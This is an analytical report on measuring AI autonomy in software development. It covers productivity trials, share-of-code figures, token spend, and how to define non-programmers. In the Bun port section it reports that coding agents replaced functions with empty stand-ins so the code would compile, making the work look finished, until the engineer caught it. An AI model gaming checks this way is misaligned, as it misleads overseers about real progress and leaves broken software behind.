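# Measuring how far AI builds software on its own: the output of non-programmers and shipped products

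## What it means for AI to build software on its own

In software development, AI autonomy is how far AI can produce working software without relying on human programming skill. Most studies of AI and software instead estimate uplift, the ratio of what a person produces with AI to what the same person produces without it. Their subjects are nearly always programmers, so it is hard to tell from these studies how much AI could do without that skill. In this report, a programmer is anyone who could write and repair working software without AI, whatever their job title. Everyone else is a non-programmer, though some people are hard to classify.

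The question of how far AI builds software on its own became practical when coding agents arrived. These are AI systems that plan, write, run and revise code over many steps. Someone who cannot program can now describe a small tool in plain words and get one that works. It is harder to say how much software is made this way, and how much that software still depends on human skill.

### One feature, from idea to upkeep

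A dental practice might want its booking website to text each patient the day before a visit. Someone first has to decide whether a patient who books this afternoon for tomorrow morning gets a text, and who gets it when the patient is a child. These decisions require knowledge of the practice and the rules on patient data, but no programming skill yet.

Then a programmer writes the code. GitHub, a code-hosting site, recommends starting with a branch, a separate line of work in which mistakes do not affect the main version. The reminder might need one new file that looks up tomorrow's appointments, plus edits to several existing files. The programmer records the work as commits, each a set of changes with a short description. GitHub advises making each commit a complete, isolated change so that a colleague can undo it later without losing the rest.

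When the branch is ready, the programmer opens a pull request, a proposal to add the changes to the shared code. Colleagues comment on particular lines and ask for corrections, and some projects block the merge until a reviewer approves it. Reviewing code takes at least as much programming skill as writing it, because the reviewer has to notice problems such as code that will text some patients at three in the morning or leave their phone numbers readable in a log file.

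AI tools now review code too. In *From Industry Claims to Empirical Reality*, Chowdhury and Ferdous (2026) found that 45% of pull requests reviewed only by AI tools were merged, compared with 68% of those reviewed only by people. They link the gap to low-quality feedback from the AI reviewers, but maintainers may also leave the proposals they care least about to those tools.

Merging adds the reminder to the main version of the code. A release then packages that version, usually with a number and a list of changes, and makes it available to users. A release also involves a good deal of work other than coding. Somebody checks the wording of the text, warns the receptionists and confirms that the practice is allowed to send such messages. According to an article from the technology publisher O'Reilly, the real hold-ups are product decisions, design reviews, quality testing, compliance, infrastructure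 and release processes. Infrastructure and much of the testing require programming skill, while the rest mostly requires knowledge of the business, its customers and the law.

The feature needs upkeep for as long as anyone uses it. If the company that delivers the texts changes its system, the reminders can stop, and someone has to find out why. Non-programmers are most vulnerable during upkeep, because software that worked on its first day can later fail in a way they cannot diagnose.

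Early evidence on how well agents' code lasts is fairly encouraging. *Not All Agents Are Equal* (2026) examined 37,623 pull requests to public GitHub projects between December 2024 and July 2025, drawn from five commercial agents and a matched human baseline. Maintainers later reversed 6.1% of the pull requests from OpenAI's Codex, about half the rate for human ones, though quality varied by vendor. People decided what to merge in these projects, so the result doesn't show how agent-written code fares where nobody in charge can read it.

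### Three generations of tools

Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) sort AI coding tools into three generations in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*. Autocomplete was the first to become widely available, with GitHub Copilot in June 2022. It suggests the next stretch of code as the programmer types, much as a phone suggests the next word. The programmer still decides what every line should do.

From early 2025, several tools became agents that work alongside a programmer. The programmer types a request, such as "send a text the day before each appointment", and the agent finds and edits the relevant files, runs the program and corrects its own errors while the programmer watches and approves. Demirer and colleagues call these synchronous agents.

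Asynchronous agents work on a task and report back when it is done. GitHub introduced one in May 2025. A person assigns it a written task, and it starts up on a remote machine, makes the changes, runs the tests and prepares a draft pull request. The person then reviews the draft and either merges it or asks for revisions. Products such as Claude Code and Codex can work interactively or asynchronously, so the boundary depends on how closely somebody supervises them.

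Demirer and colleagues also map each generation onto the steps of production:

| Step | Autocomplete | Agent alongside a person | Agent that returns when done |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lines of code | Speeds up the person | Produces them for review | Produces them, with or without review |
| Changes across files | No role | Produces them for review | Produces them, with or without review |
| Commits | No role | Speeds up the person | Produces them, with or without review |
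| Pull requests | No role | Speeds up the person | Produces them, with or without review |
| Whole projects and releases | No role | No role | No role |

Their model gives a precise distinction between AI helping people and replacing them. When AI does the work at some step and a person reviews it, the usable output is min(*a*, *φh*), where *a* is the amount the AI generates, *h* is the human time spent on review, and *φ* is the amount of AI output a person can clear per unit of review time. If *φ* is small, extra AI output goes unreviewed and adds nothing usable. As *φ* grows without limit, the need for review vanishes and the step becomes fully automated.

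Measuring autonomy also requires knowing whose time *h* is. A programmer who reads the reminder code line by line and a dentist who tries the feature on her own phone are both reviewing, but only the programmer is using programming skill. Demirer and colleagues study developers and exclude products such as Replit and Lovable because those mainly target non-developers. Their estimates are therefore strongest on what AI does for people who already write software.

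Another scheme, by the entrepreneur Dan Shapiro, grades the human's role. The programmer and blogger Willison (2026) summarised it in January. It starts at "spicy autocomplete". At a higher level, the person reviews AI-written code full-time, and above that they act something like a manager, working on specifications and plans while agents do the rest. The top level is the "dark factory", named after plants that run with nobody inside. People might stop needing programming skill somewhere between the reviewer and manager levels, since only the reviewer clearly has to be able to read code.

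Many programmers say coding agents became dependable at the end of 2025. Fowler, in *November Inflection*, emphasizes Anthropic's Opus 4.5 model used through Claude Code. A post that Willison quoted in February 2026 says coding agents "basically didn't work" before December 2025. Data that end in mid-2025, such as those on reversed pull requests, describe weaker tools.

### Capability, productivity and autonomy

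Discussions of AI and software often conflate capability, productivity and autonomy, which can change independently. Capability is what AI can do in a test, productivity is how much people produce with it, and autonomy is how little human programming skill the result needs.

The best-known capability tests come from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. According to Understanding AI, METR timed programmers it had hired on a set of tasks, then rated each model by the length of the tasks it could complete. GPT-2 (2019) could complete tasks that take a person about two seconds, and GPT-5 (2025) could complete tasks that take around three hours. Newer models can complete much longer tasks. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports that the abilities most relevant to AI research are also getting harder to measure.

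High capability does not guarantee that AI speeds up developers or works autonomously. In early 2025, when the newest models were already scoring strikingly well in programming contests, METR ran a randomised trial with open-source developers, allowing AI on some tasks and forbidding it on others. Kwa (2026), a METR researcher, recalls that AI slowed the developers by about 20% on average, while they believed it had sped them up by about as much. Autonomy was also low, since the work relied on experienced programmers throughout. AI no longer slows developers down, and Kwa notes that they have become so unwilling to work without it that METR could not run such a trial again.

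A tool can make developers more productive without being able to do much on its own. Autocomplete could not plan a feature or find its own mistakes, and it was useless to anyone who did not know what the code should look like. Yet field experiments that Demirer and colleagues cite found that it raised developers' output by roughly 26%.

Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) illustrates autonomy without a hard task or a large output. An accountant who has never used the programming language Python tells the agent exactly which reconciliation rules a script must enforce, and catches the case it gets wrong at month-end. The task would be easy for a modern model, and one short script is a small output, but no programmer's skill went into it. Uplift can't be used to measure this case properly either, because the accountant would have produced no script without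 AI, and a ratio with a denominator of zero is undefined.

Anthropic, which makes Claude Code, uses "autonomy" in a different sense. Its researchers had an AI classifier read about 400,000 interactive sessions from October 2025 to April 2026 and attribute each meaningful decision to the person or to Claude. People made about 70% of the planning decisions (what to do, what counts as finished), and Claude made about 80% of the execution decisions (which files to change, what code to write). The researchers also counted the actions Claude took per prompt, typically about five for a novice at the task and about twelve for an expert.

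Measured by actions per prompt, the agent looks most independent when the person directing it knows the most about the task. The figure describes delegation well, but it does not measure independence from human skill. An expert programmer who hands over a long job with one precise instruction would score high, even if writing that instruction required twenty years of programming experience.

### What outsiders can see

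Much of the interest in autonomy comes from people trying to judge how fast AI is advancing, and in particular whether it has begun to speed up its own development. In *What Indicators Should We Watch to Disambiguate AGI Timelines?* (2025), Steve Newman, a software engineer with 35 years' experience, lists signs that would help distinguish a slow path of AI progress from a fast one. On the slow path, AI has no world-changing impact by 2035. Even on the fast path, artificial general intelligence (AGI) is very unlikely to arrive before the end of 2028. Newman defines AGI as AI that can cost-effectively replace people in more than 95% of economic activity.

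Newman judged the most important question to be how far AI is accelerating AI research, and doubted that anyone outside the leading laboratories would be able to see the answer. The list therefore consists of things the public can observe:

- reasoning ability that keeps improving and extends to problems without clear right answers
- work that does not fit in a chat window, such as drafting a marketing campaign from a company's internal files
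- fewer silly mistakes and more resistance to trickery
- wide use of agents in open settings, and on tasks of growing length
- adoption beyond enthusiasts
- at least one larger model that improves on many fronts at once
- data-centre spending that keeps growing geometrically
- unexpected breakthroughs, about one a year

In the fast scenario, Newman expected major progress on many of these in 2025 and on more or less all of them in 2026. Newman later commented that the world was closer to the fast scenario than to the slow one, though not fully in it.

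Software made without programmers came up in the discussion under the list, though not in the list itself. The forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo proposed testing whether he, "as a non-coder", could describe a website or a machine-learning experiment to AI agents and have it done as quickly and well as a competent professional would. This tests autonomy in the sense used here. Commenters disagreed about how much passing it would reveal about AI research. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, argued in the same thread that very fast, cheap engineering could multiply the labour going into AI research tenfold. Another commenter replied that progress is limited mainly by computing power and by senior researchers' judgement about what to try. On that view, AI could make programmers unnecessary for most software and still speed up AI research only modestly.

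The labs have become somewhat more transparent since Newman wrote. In *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, Anthropic acknowledges that the world cannot see inside them and proposes publishing how much of the research AI performs, how well people oversee its agents, and how the company divides its computing power. Campbell (2026) reported in *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work* that Anthropic put the share of its research and development that Claude "leads" at 26%.

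In November an outside group, METR, got unusually deep access for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). According to AP (2026), its main finding was that development was running about twice as fast as a year earlier. But Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying it could help competitors, so readers have to take much of the reasoning behind METR's conclusion on trust.

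Public indicators are cruder, but outsiders can examine them without a lab's permission. Four of them help show how far AI builds software on its own. The most direct is how much code non-programmers contribute at their companies. The second is the coding experience of founders at small firms, which shows whether people still need to know how to code, or have a partner who does, to start a software business. The third is the marginal effect of AI on code production, which is how much output changes when a firm adds or removes a little AI or a programmer. This is a measurable counterpart to the thought experiment in which every programmer disappears. The fourth is the number of shipped products, such as new apps and releases, which includes only software that has reached people who can use it.

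## Why programmer productivity is a weak measure of autonomy

A programmer's productivity gain from AI is a weak measure of autonomy because the programmer and the AI both contribute to the output. Suppose a programmer at a dental practice uses an AI agent to finish a reminder feature in half the usual time. Both worked on the feature, and a productivity study measures only their combined output.

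The programmer also supplies whatever the AI lacks, usually without anyone noticing. If the agent's code would text patients at three in the morning because it uses the wrong time zone, the programmer corrects it. The merged code then looks the same as if the agent had got the time zone right, and the work takes only a little longer.

A programmer's productivity gain alone can't show how much the AI still needed the programmer. A twofold gain could come from an AI that does nearly all the programming, or from one that writes code quickly but needs constant correction.

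### Two worlds with the same uplift

A programmer who works 160 hours a month and spends 16 hours on each feature finishes 10 features a month. If AI cuts the time per feature to 8 hours, the programmer finishes 20.

In a high-autonomy world, the AI does the programming, and a person spends those 8 hours deciding what the feature should do, talking to the people who will use it and trying it out. A non-programmer can do all these tasks, so someone who used to finish no features can now attempt 20 a month, and 18 of them work.

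In a world where AI has little autonomy, the programmer spends the 8 hours reading the AI's code and correcting its mistakes. A non-programmer can't do that, so 19 of their 20 attempts fail in ways they can't diagnose, and the one that works is simple enough for the AI to get right without help.

| Features a month | High-autonomy world | Low-autonomy world |
|---|---|---|
| Programmer without AI | 10 | 10 |
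| Programmer with AI | 20 | 20 |
| Uplift | 2 | 2 |
| Non-programmer without AI | 0 | 0 |
| Non-programmer with AI | 18 | 1 |

The same productivity gain among programmers could come from AI that lets non-programmers build software or from AI that doesn't. Let *Y*(*s*, *a*) be the monthly output of a person with programming skill *s* who uses AI of quality *a*. Productivity studies estimate *Y*(*s*, *a*) / *Y*(*s*, 0) for people with high *s*, while autonomy concerns *Y*(0, *a*). Inferring the second from the first requires an assumption about how skill and AI combine. If their contributions add up, a rise from 10 to 20 features a month means that the AI contributes 10, and a non-programmer using it should also produce 10. If AI multiplies what skill produces, the same rise implies that a non-programmer still produces nothing.

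Shore (2026), in *Measuring AI's Impact on Delivery Speed*, points out that software has no standard unit of output. Features vary widely in size, and story points, the scores many teams use to size their work, are arbitrary. Researchers can partly get round this by comparing the same people on similar tasks, but those comparisons still don't measure what a non-programmer would have produced.

One early experiment shows how much work a programmer may have to add to an AI's code. In METR's *Research Update*, researchers gave an agent running Claude 3.7 Sonnet, an early-2025 model, 18 real tasks from two large open-source projects. The projects' maintainers had needed 1.3 hours per task on average. The agent's code passed the maintainers' tests 38% of the time. The researchers reviewed 15 of its submissions and judged none of them ready to merge. They estimated that a person would need 42 minutes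 on average to fix a submission, and 26 minutes on average to fix one that had passed the tests.

A maintainer could do that repair, and a productivity study would count the result as the maintainer's output with AI, but a non-programmer with the same code couldn't fix it. But some of the faults were in documentation and formatting, which matter in a project with hundreds of contributors and hardly at all in a dentist's private tool.

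Models have improved a great deal since then, but someone may still have to finish the work. Hong (2026) reports in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that the research group Epoch AI tried six models on tasks from its own work, and none met its standard for an employee.

The work people do is also changing. *How Do Practitioners Build SE Agents?* (Lyu, Williams and colleagues, 2026) draws on interviews with 20 people who build software agents and a survey of 80 more. As code became easier to write, effort shifted to requirements, coordination, reviewing generated code and evaluating how agents behave. Some of this work requires programming skill and some doesn't, so even a detailed record of programmers' hours would need careful sorting before anyone could learn much about autonomy from it.

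### METR's developer trials

The 2025 METR trial, in which AI slowed developers down by 19%, remains the best-known attempt to measure uplift by experiment. According to the abstract, reproduced in Language Log's *The effect of AI tools on coding*, 16 experienced developers completed 246 tasks in mature open-source projects they had worked on for an average of five years. On tasks that allowed AI, they mostly used Cursor Pro, a code editor, with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet.

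METR ran the trial partly to learn how close a role might be to automation, according to *AI coding may not be helping as much as you think* (Marcus, 2025). The slowdown among experts was a poor guide to that. METR took the 18 tasks for its agent experiment from the same trial, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, working alone, passed the tests on more than a third of its attempts. So a model could do a fair amount of the core programming by itself while access to such models was slowing experts down.

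In August 2025 METR began a second trial with newer tools. Becker, Rush and colleagues (2026), in *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design*, explain why they no longer trust its results. It had 57 developers, 10 of them from the original group, and covered more than 800 tasks in 143 code repositories. The raw data pointed towards a speedup:

| Group | Change in task time with AI | Confidence interval |
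|---|---|---|
| Original trial, early 2025 | 19% longer | 2% to 39% longer |
| Original developers who returned | 18% shorter | 38% shorter to 9% longer |
| Newly recruited developers | 4% shorter | 15% shorter to 9% longer |

The main problem was that developers were reluctant to work without AI. More of them declined to take part as a result, and 30% to 50% of those who joined told METR that they held back some tasks because they might have to do them without AI. One reported avoiding tasks that would take 2 hours with AI and 20 without it, so the data left out tasks that AI would have sped up tenfold.

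METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which probably discouraged some people from taking part. Developers who ran several agents at once struggled to say how long any one task had taken. METR concluded that its estimate was probably a lower bound on the true speedup.

*Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (2026), an outside reanalysis, tried to estimate how much the missing tasks and developers affected the result. METR's data gave an overall speedup of about 6%. Filling the gaps with values that deliberately leaned towards large speedups raised this to about 20%. That suggests a moderate bias, but the estimate depends heavily on assumptions about the unobserved tasks.

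The missing tasks may be the most important ones for measuring autonomy. If AI can cut a task from 20 hours to 2, it is probably doing most of the programming, but the trial could not have confirmed this even if developers had submitted every such task.

METR listed several replacements, including shorter trials with better pay, and assigning each developer to work either always or never with AI. The second option would fix the problem of withheld tasks but make recruitment even harder. METR (2026) also surveyed people, asking separately how much faster AI made them and how much more value they produced, since someone can work quickly on things that hardly matter. The researchers regard surveys as flawed but useful, and say the worst flaw is that people struggle to answer complex quantitative questions accurately.

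In the newest study design, all participants use AI. METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) randomly assigned participants to Claude Fable 5 or the older Claude Opus 4.6 and gave everyone eight hours to make the same model fine-tuning script run faster. Those with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what the others achieved in eight, a 1.8-fold speedup.

This design lets everyone keep using AI, so it avoids the refusals that spoiled the second trial. But it compares one model with another and has no baseline of work done without AI. Learning about autonomy requires comparing people with different skills who use the same model, which Anthropic has approximated using its records of Claude Code sessions.

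### The share of code that AI writes

Companies often report what fraction of their code comes from AI. This may seem closer to a measure of autonomy than programmer productivity is, because it separates the AI's part from the human's. According to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, Claude wrote more than 80% of the code the company merged as of May 2026, up from low single digits before Claude Code's first release in February 2025.

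Some individuals report even more. Nolan (2026), in *Top engineers at Anthropic, OpenAI say AI now writes 100% of their code*, quotes Boris Cherny, the head of Claude Code, as saying he had not written any code for over two months. Cherny is still an expert programmer, and an author's share of the lines doesn't measure the skill that goes into instructions, corrections and rejected drafts. AI could write every line in both of the imaginary worlds above, for programmers and non-programmers alike.

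The share is a poor guide to productivity as well. It is tempting to reason that if AI writes 90% of the code, people contribute only a tenth of it and output must have risen tenfold. That holds only if people still write as much by hand as they used to. Take an engineer who wrote 100 lines a day before AI:

| Lines by hand | Lines by AI | AI's share | Total compared with before |
|---|---|---|---|
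| 10 | 90 | 90% | The same |
| 20 | 180 | 90% | 2 times |
| 100 | 900 | 90% | 10 times |

Even the last column measures the number of lines, not their value. Redwood Research's *Is 90% of code at Anthropic being written by AIs?* emphasizes this point most. In March 2025, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, predicted that AI would write 90% of code within three to six months. About seven months later, Redwood, an AI safety group, checked the prediction and estimated that AI wrote roughly half of the lines merged at Anthropic. The share was closer to 90% if one counted all code that was at all useful, including scripts run once and thrown away.

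Redwood guessed that even if AI really wrote 90% of the code, engineers would be less than twice as productive, because AI lets people generate a lot of low-value code with little effort. A reader objected that good organisations hold developers responsible for the quality of what they submit, and expected a gain of at least fourfold. But code could meet that quality standard and still have little value. For example, a web page for browsing experiment results can be flawless even if nobody would have bothered to build it by hand. Kwa suggests that such marginal code might be worth only 5% to 20% as much as normal code.

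Redwood's guess concerned the models of late 2025, but a more recent comparison still shows a wide gap between the share of code AI writes and the pace of work. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) summarises METR's assessment of Anthropic, which gave a central estimate of a doubled pace and a range from 1.1 to 2.9 times, depending on how one analyses the benchmarks. Naive arithmetic would turn an 80% share of code into a fivefold gain. Research also depends on computing power and good ideas, so there is no reason to expect the two figures to match, but the gap shows that the share of code is a poor guide to the pace of work.

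Amodei also doesn't equate the share of code Claude writes with the share of engineers it replaces. *Anthropic Says AI Now Writes 90% of Its Code*, in MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East, quotes him as saying that a company where Claude writes 90% of the code usually needs just as many software engineers, and possibly more, because each can accomplish more.

### What token spend measures

Some companies have tried measuring AI use instead. AI models process text in small units called tokens, and providers charge by the token, so a company can see how much each engineer uses its agents. Managers have begun to treat heavy use as a sign of good work. *The AI Era's Lines of Code?* (Agarwal, Lvova and colleagues, 2026) reports that Salesforce set minimum monthly spending targets and that a Meta employee built a dashboard on which colleagues competed to use the most tokens.

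Agarwal and colleagues tested whether spending tracks output at JetBrains, a company that sells programming tools and employs some of the researchers. They matched the token use of 404 engineers with their commits over five weeks in summer 2026. When engineers spent twice as much as usual, they made only about 10% more commits that week. In weeks with similar numbers of commits, heavy users (at the 90th percentile) spent 39 to 240 times as much as light users (at the 10th).

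Most of the variation was between engineers. Some people work through agents far more than others, whatever they produce. The model also matters. In weeks when engineers used a newly released model, they used about 45% more tokens for the same number of commits. A company could see its spending rise after a release and mistake that for a rise in output.

These are associations, because the engineers chose how much to use the agents. But Agarwal and colleagues also cite a company that told its engineers to merge twice as many pull requests. They did, and token spending rose at least twentyfold.

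Some of the spending that doesn't lead to commits is useful. In a separate survey at JetBrains, technical staff said in 89% of their evaluations of coding agents that they had used the agents for something other than writing code, such as research, planning or data analysis. Some of the spending is also wasted, and the most common complaint about lost time was wrong or poor output, including answers that looked plausible.

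A deeper problem with token spend as a measure of autonomy is that it can rise both when an agent works alone for hours and when it keeps failing and trying again. In the benchmark studies that Agarwal and colleagues review, failed attempts cost more than successful ones. Token counts also leave out engineers' time, which costs JetBrains more than the tokens do. Agarwal and colleagues quote a newsletter from DX, which publishes a set of productivity metrics, on the general point that the same number can now come from "very different combinations of human and AI behavior".

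The survey also found that in 58% of evaluations of coding agents, people had taken on work they would otherwise have skipped. Uplift is undefined for that work, as it is for the accountant's script, even when professional programmers do it.

### The Bun port

In May 2026 Jarred Sumner used Claude to translate Bun from the programming language Zig to Rust. Bun runs JavaScript outside a web browser and has more than 22 million downloads a month. It contained 535,496 lines of Zig, excluding comments. *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Sumner, 2026) describes how one engineer closely supervised the agents and merged the new version after 11 days. Anthropic owns Bun and employs Sumner, who used a version of Claude Fable 5 that the company had not yet released.

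About 64 copies of Claude worked at once during the busiest periods. For each piece of code, one copy wrote the Rust version, at least two others looked for reasons it was wrong, and another applied the corrections. The first complete draft produced about 16,000 errors when Sumner tried to compile it into a runnable program. The copies fixed them overnight. The whole job would have cost about $165,000 at Anthropic's public prices.

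Sumner estimates that three engineers who knew the code well would have needed about a year to do the port. Compared with those three person-years, eleven days is an uplift of about 100 times. But Sumner also says that the team would never have spent that year, so the realistic alternative was no port.

It would be easy to conclude that Claude rewrote half a million lines on its own. Much of the work did happen without anyone at the keyboard. But Sumner, who created Bun, supplied expert judgement at several points where the project could have gone wrong:

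- Before any translation began, he spent about three hours with Claude working out how patterns in Zig should map onto Rust, and then read the resulting guide himself.
- He tried the process on 3 files before running it on all 1,448.
- Two minutes into the full run, the agents started interfering with each other's unsaved work, and he changed their instructions.
- When he asked them to get the code to compile, they replaced the troublesome functions with empty stand-ins. He noticed, and told the reviewing agents to reject such workarounds.
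- Before merging, he checked that the tests were really running, and he compared a lot of the old and new code side by side.

The empty stand-ins are the most revealing of these. They would have reduced the number of errors, so someone who could not read code might have thought the work was going well.

Bun was also unusually well suited to a rewrite with AI. The old program already defined what the new one should do, and its tests make over a million separate checks. Gergely says in *What can we learn from Bun's rapid Rust rewrite with AI?* that repeating the rewrite requires a motivated engineer who knows the code very well, an extremely robust set of tests and a willingness to spend heavily on tokens. Willison's description of the port as "an extremely sophisticated piece of agentic engineering" praises the engineer as much as the model.

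The port held up well. Sumner reports 19 known regressions, features that used to work and then broke, and the team has fixed them all. The new version also fixes 128 bugs from the last Zig release. The port is remarkable evidence of what an expert can now direct a model to do. Measuring how much it depended on the expert would require giving the same model, tests and budget to someone who can read neither language.

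### Objections

Very large productivity gains are some evidence of autonomy, because they put a firm limit on how much skilled time the AI needs, provided that the finished work is comparable. If a feature took 16 hours before AI, a twofold uplift leaves room for up to 8 hours of skilled programming, while a hundredfold uplift leaves less than 10 minutes.

Large gains do not show that the AI could do without those 10 minutes. In Demirer and colleagues' model of review, usable output can grow enormously as each hour of review clears more AI work, but it falls to zero if nobody reviews the work. Without the few minutes in which someone notices that the agents have filled a program with empty functions, there may be no working program. Small gains, in turn, do not show that autonomy is low. In the high-autonomy world, uplift is only 2 because programmers spend their time on things that AI has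 not made faster.

Measuring non-programmers directly avoids this problem but introduces others. Low output from non-programmers can understate autonomy, because they may produce little for reasons other than the AI's limits. An office worker may have no access to the company's code, no time to experiment and no idea that an agent could help. Many non-programmers have never had to describe software precisely enough for anybody to build it. But the people who try first are likely to be keen and technically minded, so their results can overstate what everyone else could do.

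A non-programmer can fail to get working software because the request was unclear or because nobody present could diagnose a bug. Only the second kind of failure shows a need for programming skill. Comparing programmers and non-programmers who know the same business equally well would separate the two causes better than simply counting successes or failures.

A harder objection is that most of what non-programmers make is probably small, and a working booking form is weak evidence that AI could build or maintain something like Bun. Large systems have interacting parts, years of earlier decisions that new work must respect, and many users who are affected when something breaks. The available evidence tends to cover small software made without experts and large software made with them. Large software made without experts would be the most informative evidence, and a count of small applications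 is no substitute for it. At a minimum, a count should record each program's size, how many people rely on it and whether it still works months later.

Finally, the measure may saturate. Once almost anyone can get a simple tool working on the first try, further improvements in AI will hardly change the success rate. The number of tools might keep growing because people want more, or level off because they have enough. In the high-autonomy world, non-programmers already succeed 18 times out of 20, so only harder projects could show much more progress.

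Programmer uplift may keep rising long after that, and it is the better measure for some purposes. AI companies employ many programmers, so anyone asking how much AI speeds up its own development needs to know how much it helps experts.

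## Who counts as a non-programmer, and what coding skill still adds

To measure what non-programmers build, researchers must decide who counts as one. They can sort people by job title, by how much coding they have done, or by testing what code they can write and fix without AI. Testing is the most accurate method because it measures the skill directly. It also takes the most time, so most data are based on job titles or experience.

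Linear, which sells project-tracking software, sorts the people in its data by job title. Anthropic uses a classifier to infer occupations from clues in each Claude Code session, such as file names and vocabulary. About 70% of sessions contain enough clues to assign an occupation. A lawyer who builds a script to flag missing clauses in contracts counts as a lawyer, even if the whole session is software work. This is a sensible way to classify jobs, but it can't show whether the lawyer could have written the script without Claude.

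Asking about experience is a better way to measure skill, though people can spend a long time around code without learning to fix it. *Is This Code Mine?* (2026) surveyed students who had used agents to build 18 applications totaling 780,614 lines of code. Before the assignment, 70% used AI for programming at least once a day. Yet 55% did not believe they could debug an error without help, and 52% did not believe they could write tests. A survey question about experience might class many of these students as programmers even if they did not think they could fix their own code without help.

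A test of coding skill could ask someone to fix a fault in a small program and add a feature, without using AI. Two studies of students have used partial versions of this test. *Computer Science Achievement and Writing Skills Predict Vibe Coding Proficiency* (Thorgeirsson, Weidmann and Su, 2026) used 12 questions from an established computing exam, written in a made-up notation so that nobody gained from knowing a particular language. *(Im)Paired Programming* (Balepur, Baumler and colleagues, 2026) asked students to extend a program without the AI agent that some of them had used to write it. The students could still use a chatbot that gave only short, generic snippets, because a complete ban on AI is hard to enforce.

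### Four hard cases

Some product managers have computer science degrees but write no code at work. If one of them builds a customer dashboard with an agent, a count based on job titles will treat it as software made without programming skill, even if she read and corrected every line. A count based on degrees would classify her as a programmer. A coding test would settle the matter, and the result would depend on how much she remembers.

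Engineering managers who stopped coding years ago are similarly hard to classify, and there are now many of them. Engineering Enablement's *AI Impact Report* (2026), which draws on more than 400 companies, found that engineering managers were shipping four times as much code as six months earlier. The previous quarter's edition found that managers who used AI daily were shipping twice as many pull requests. DX, which produced the report and sells analytics on software teams, concludes that the definition of a developer is expanding.

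But most engineering managers were programmers first. Willison (2026) knows a number of people who are coding again after management or parenthood left them no time for it. They used to need two to four hours to get back into a project, and with AI they can do something useful in half an hour. Willison thinks their coding experience still helps a great deal, even when it is a few years out of date, and that management experience helps too, because agents, like people, need clear goals and enough context. For these people, AI makes up for a lack of time more than a lack of skill. The fourfold rise also starts from a low base, since a manager who goes from one pull request a month to four still contributes very little.

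A marketer who has never studied programming but has spent a year directing agents is harder to classify, because she may have learned what a database is, why to ask for tests and what common error messages mean. *The Amplifier and the Evangelist*, a blog post by someone who is not a developer, describes nearly two years of building email extensions and other tools with AI. The code mostly works, but engineers who look at it sometimes find that it rests on assumptions the writer never specified. The writer has learned to get software built but still can't tell from the code what it does, and a test would probably still classify them as a non-programmer.

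Some non-programmers will learn to read code as they build with AI, which makes it harder to measure non-programmers' output over time. If researchers classify people only once, growth in their output will reflect both better AI and their own learning. If researchers retest everyone each year and remove those who now pass, the remaining group will consist of the people who learned least. Recruiting new beginners each year and giving them the same tasks would avoid both problems.

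A scientist may write Python scripts to clean measurements and draw graphs, yet not know how to build a booking site with accounts and payments. Any test of whether she counts as a non-programmer therefore has to involve the kind of software being studied. She also has scientific knowledge that most programmers lack. *The Customer Is the Builder* (Malo, Yu and Qiu, 2026) mentions a physicist who supervised a coding agent and spotted an invalid physical calculation that had passed its numerical tests.

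| Person | By job title | By experience | By a test without AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Product manager with a computing degree | Non-programmer | Programmer | Probably a programmer |
| Engineering manager who stopped coding | Depends on the employer's categories | Programmer | Probably a programmer, if a rusty one |
| Marketer after a year with agents | Non-programmer | Unclear | Probably a non-programmer |
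| Scientist who writes scripts | Non-programmer | Programmer | Programmer for scripts, perhaps not for web applications |

Classifying people by job title therefore tends to make AI look more autonomous than it is, because some of the people counted as non-programmers can program. This error may grow with adoption and so distort trends, since people who once learned to code are probably among the first to start building things when agents make it quick. A company that has only titles could reduce the error by testing a small sample of the employees who contribute code, then using the results to estimate how much of the total came from people who could have written it themselves.

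### The same agent and the same task

The cleanest way to measure what programming skill still adds is to give programmers and non-programmers the same agent and task, and compare how much working software they produce. In the earlier notation, where *Y*(*s*, *a*) is the output of someone with skill *s* using AI of quality *a*, the difference is *Y*(*s*, *a*) − *Y*(0, *a*).

This comparison distinguishes the two imaginary worlds, which uplift could not do. The gap between the two groups is 2 features a month in the high-autonomy world and 19 in the low-autonomy one. Researchers should report both groups' results as well as the gap, because the gap also disappears when a task is so hard that everyone fails or so easy that everyone succeeds.

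How much coding skill appears to add can depend on the task a study uses. Much of the research concerns vibe coding, in which a person describes software to an AI and checks it by running it, without reading the code. In their review *Vibe Coding*, Michels, Abu Ghazaleh and colleagues (2026) conjectured that AI's productivity gains are real on new code and shrink or reverse on mature code. None of the studies they reviewed was designed to test this. If they are right, programming skill probably also matters more on mature code, where someone has to understand what is already there.

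A single session may also be too short to show the gap. *ViBench, a Benchmark on Vibe Coding* found that AI models could add features to a stable, well-made codebase more easily than create an application from scratch. But seven of the nine models did worse when extending their own earlier code. Non-programmers who keep using a tool usually depend on this kind of extension, because an agent wrote all their existing code. A fair comparison would include several rounds of changes, preferably some weeks apart.

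The measured gap between programmers and non-programmers also depends on who judges the software. People who can't read code can only check how it behaves when they try it, so they will miss faults that appear later or under unusual conditions. Judges who only click through an application will tend to find a smaller gap than judges who also inspect the code. Clicking through may be enough for a private tool with one user, but it is not enough for anything that holds patients' phone numbers.

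General ability is the hardest factor to separate from coding skill. People who learned to program may also reason or write better than those who didn't, and either could help them direct an agent. Since researchers can't assign years of programming experience at random, they can measure other abilities and adjust for them, or teach programming to a randomly chosen half of a group of beginners. The teaching experiment would be slow and would only show the effect of a little skill.

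### Trials that compare skill levels

The study by Thorgeirsson and colleagues comes closest to this design. They gave 100 university students in Zurich the same agent, running Claude Sonnet 4, and the same three tasks. Students explored a working application and then had to get the agent to reproduce or add to it. They never saw any code. A grader then scored each feature without knowing whose work it was.

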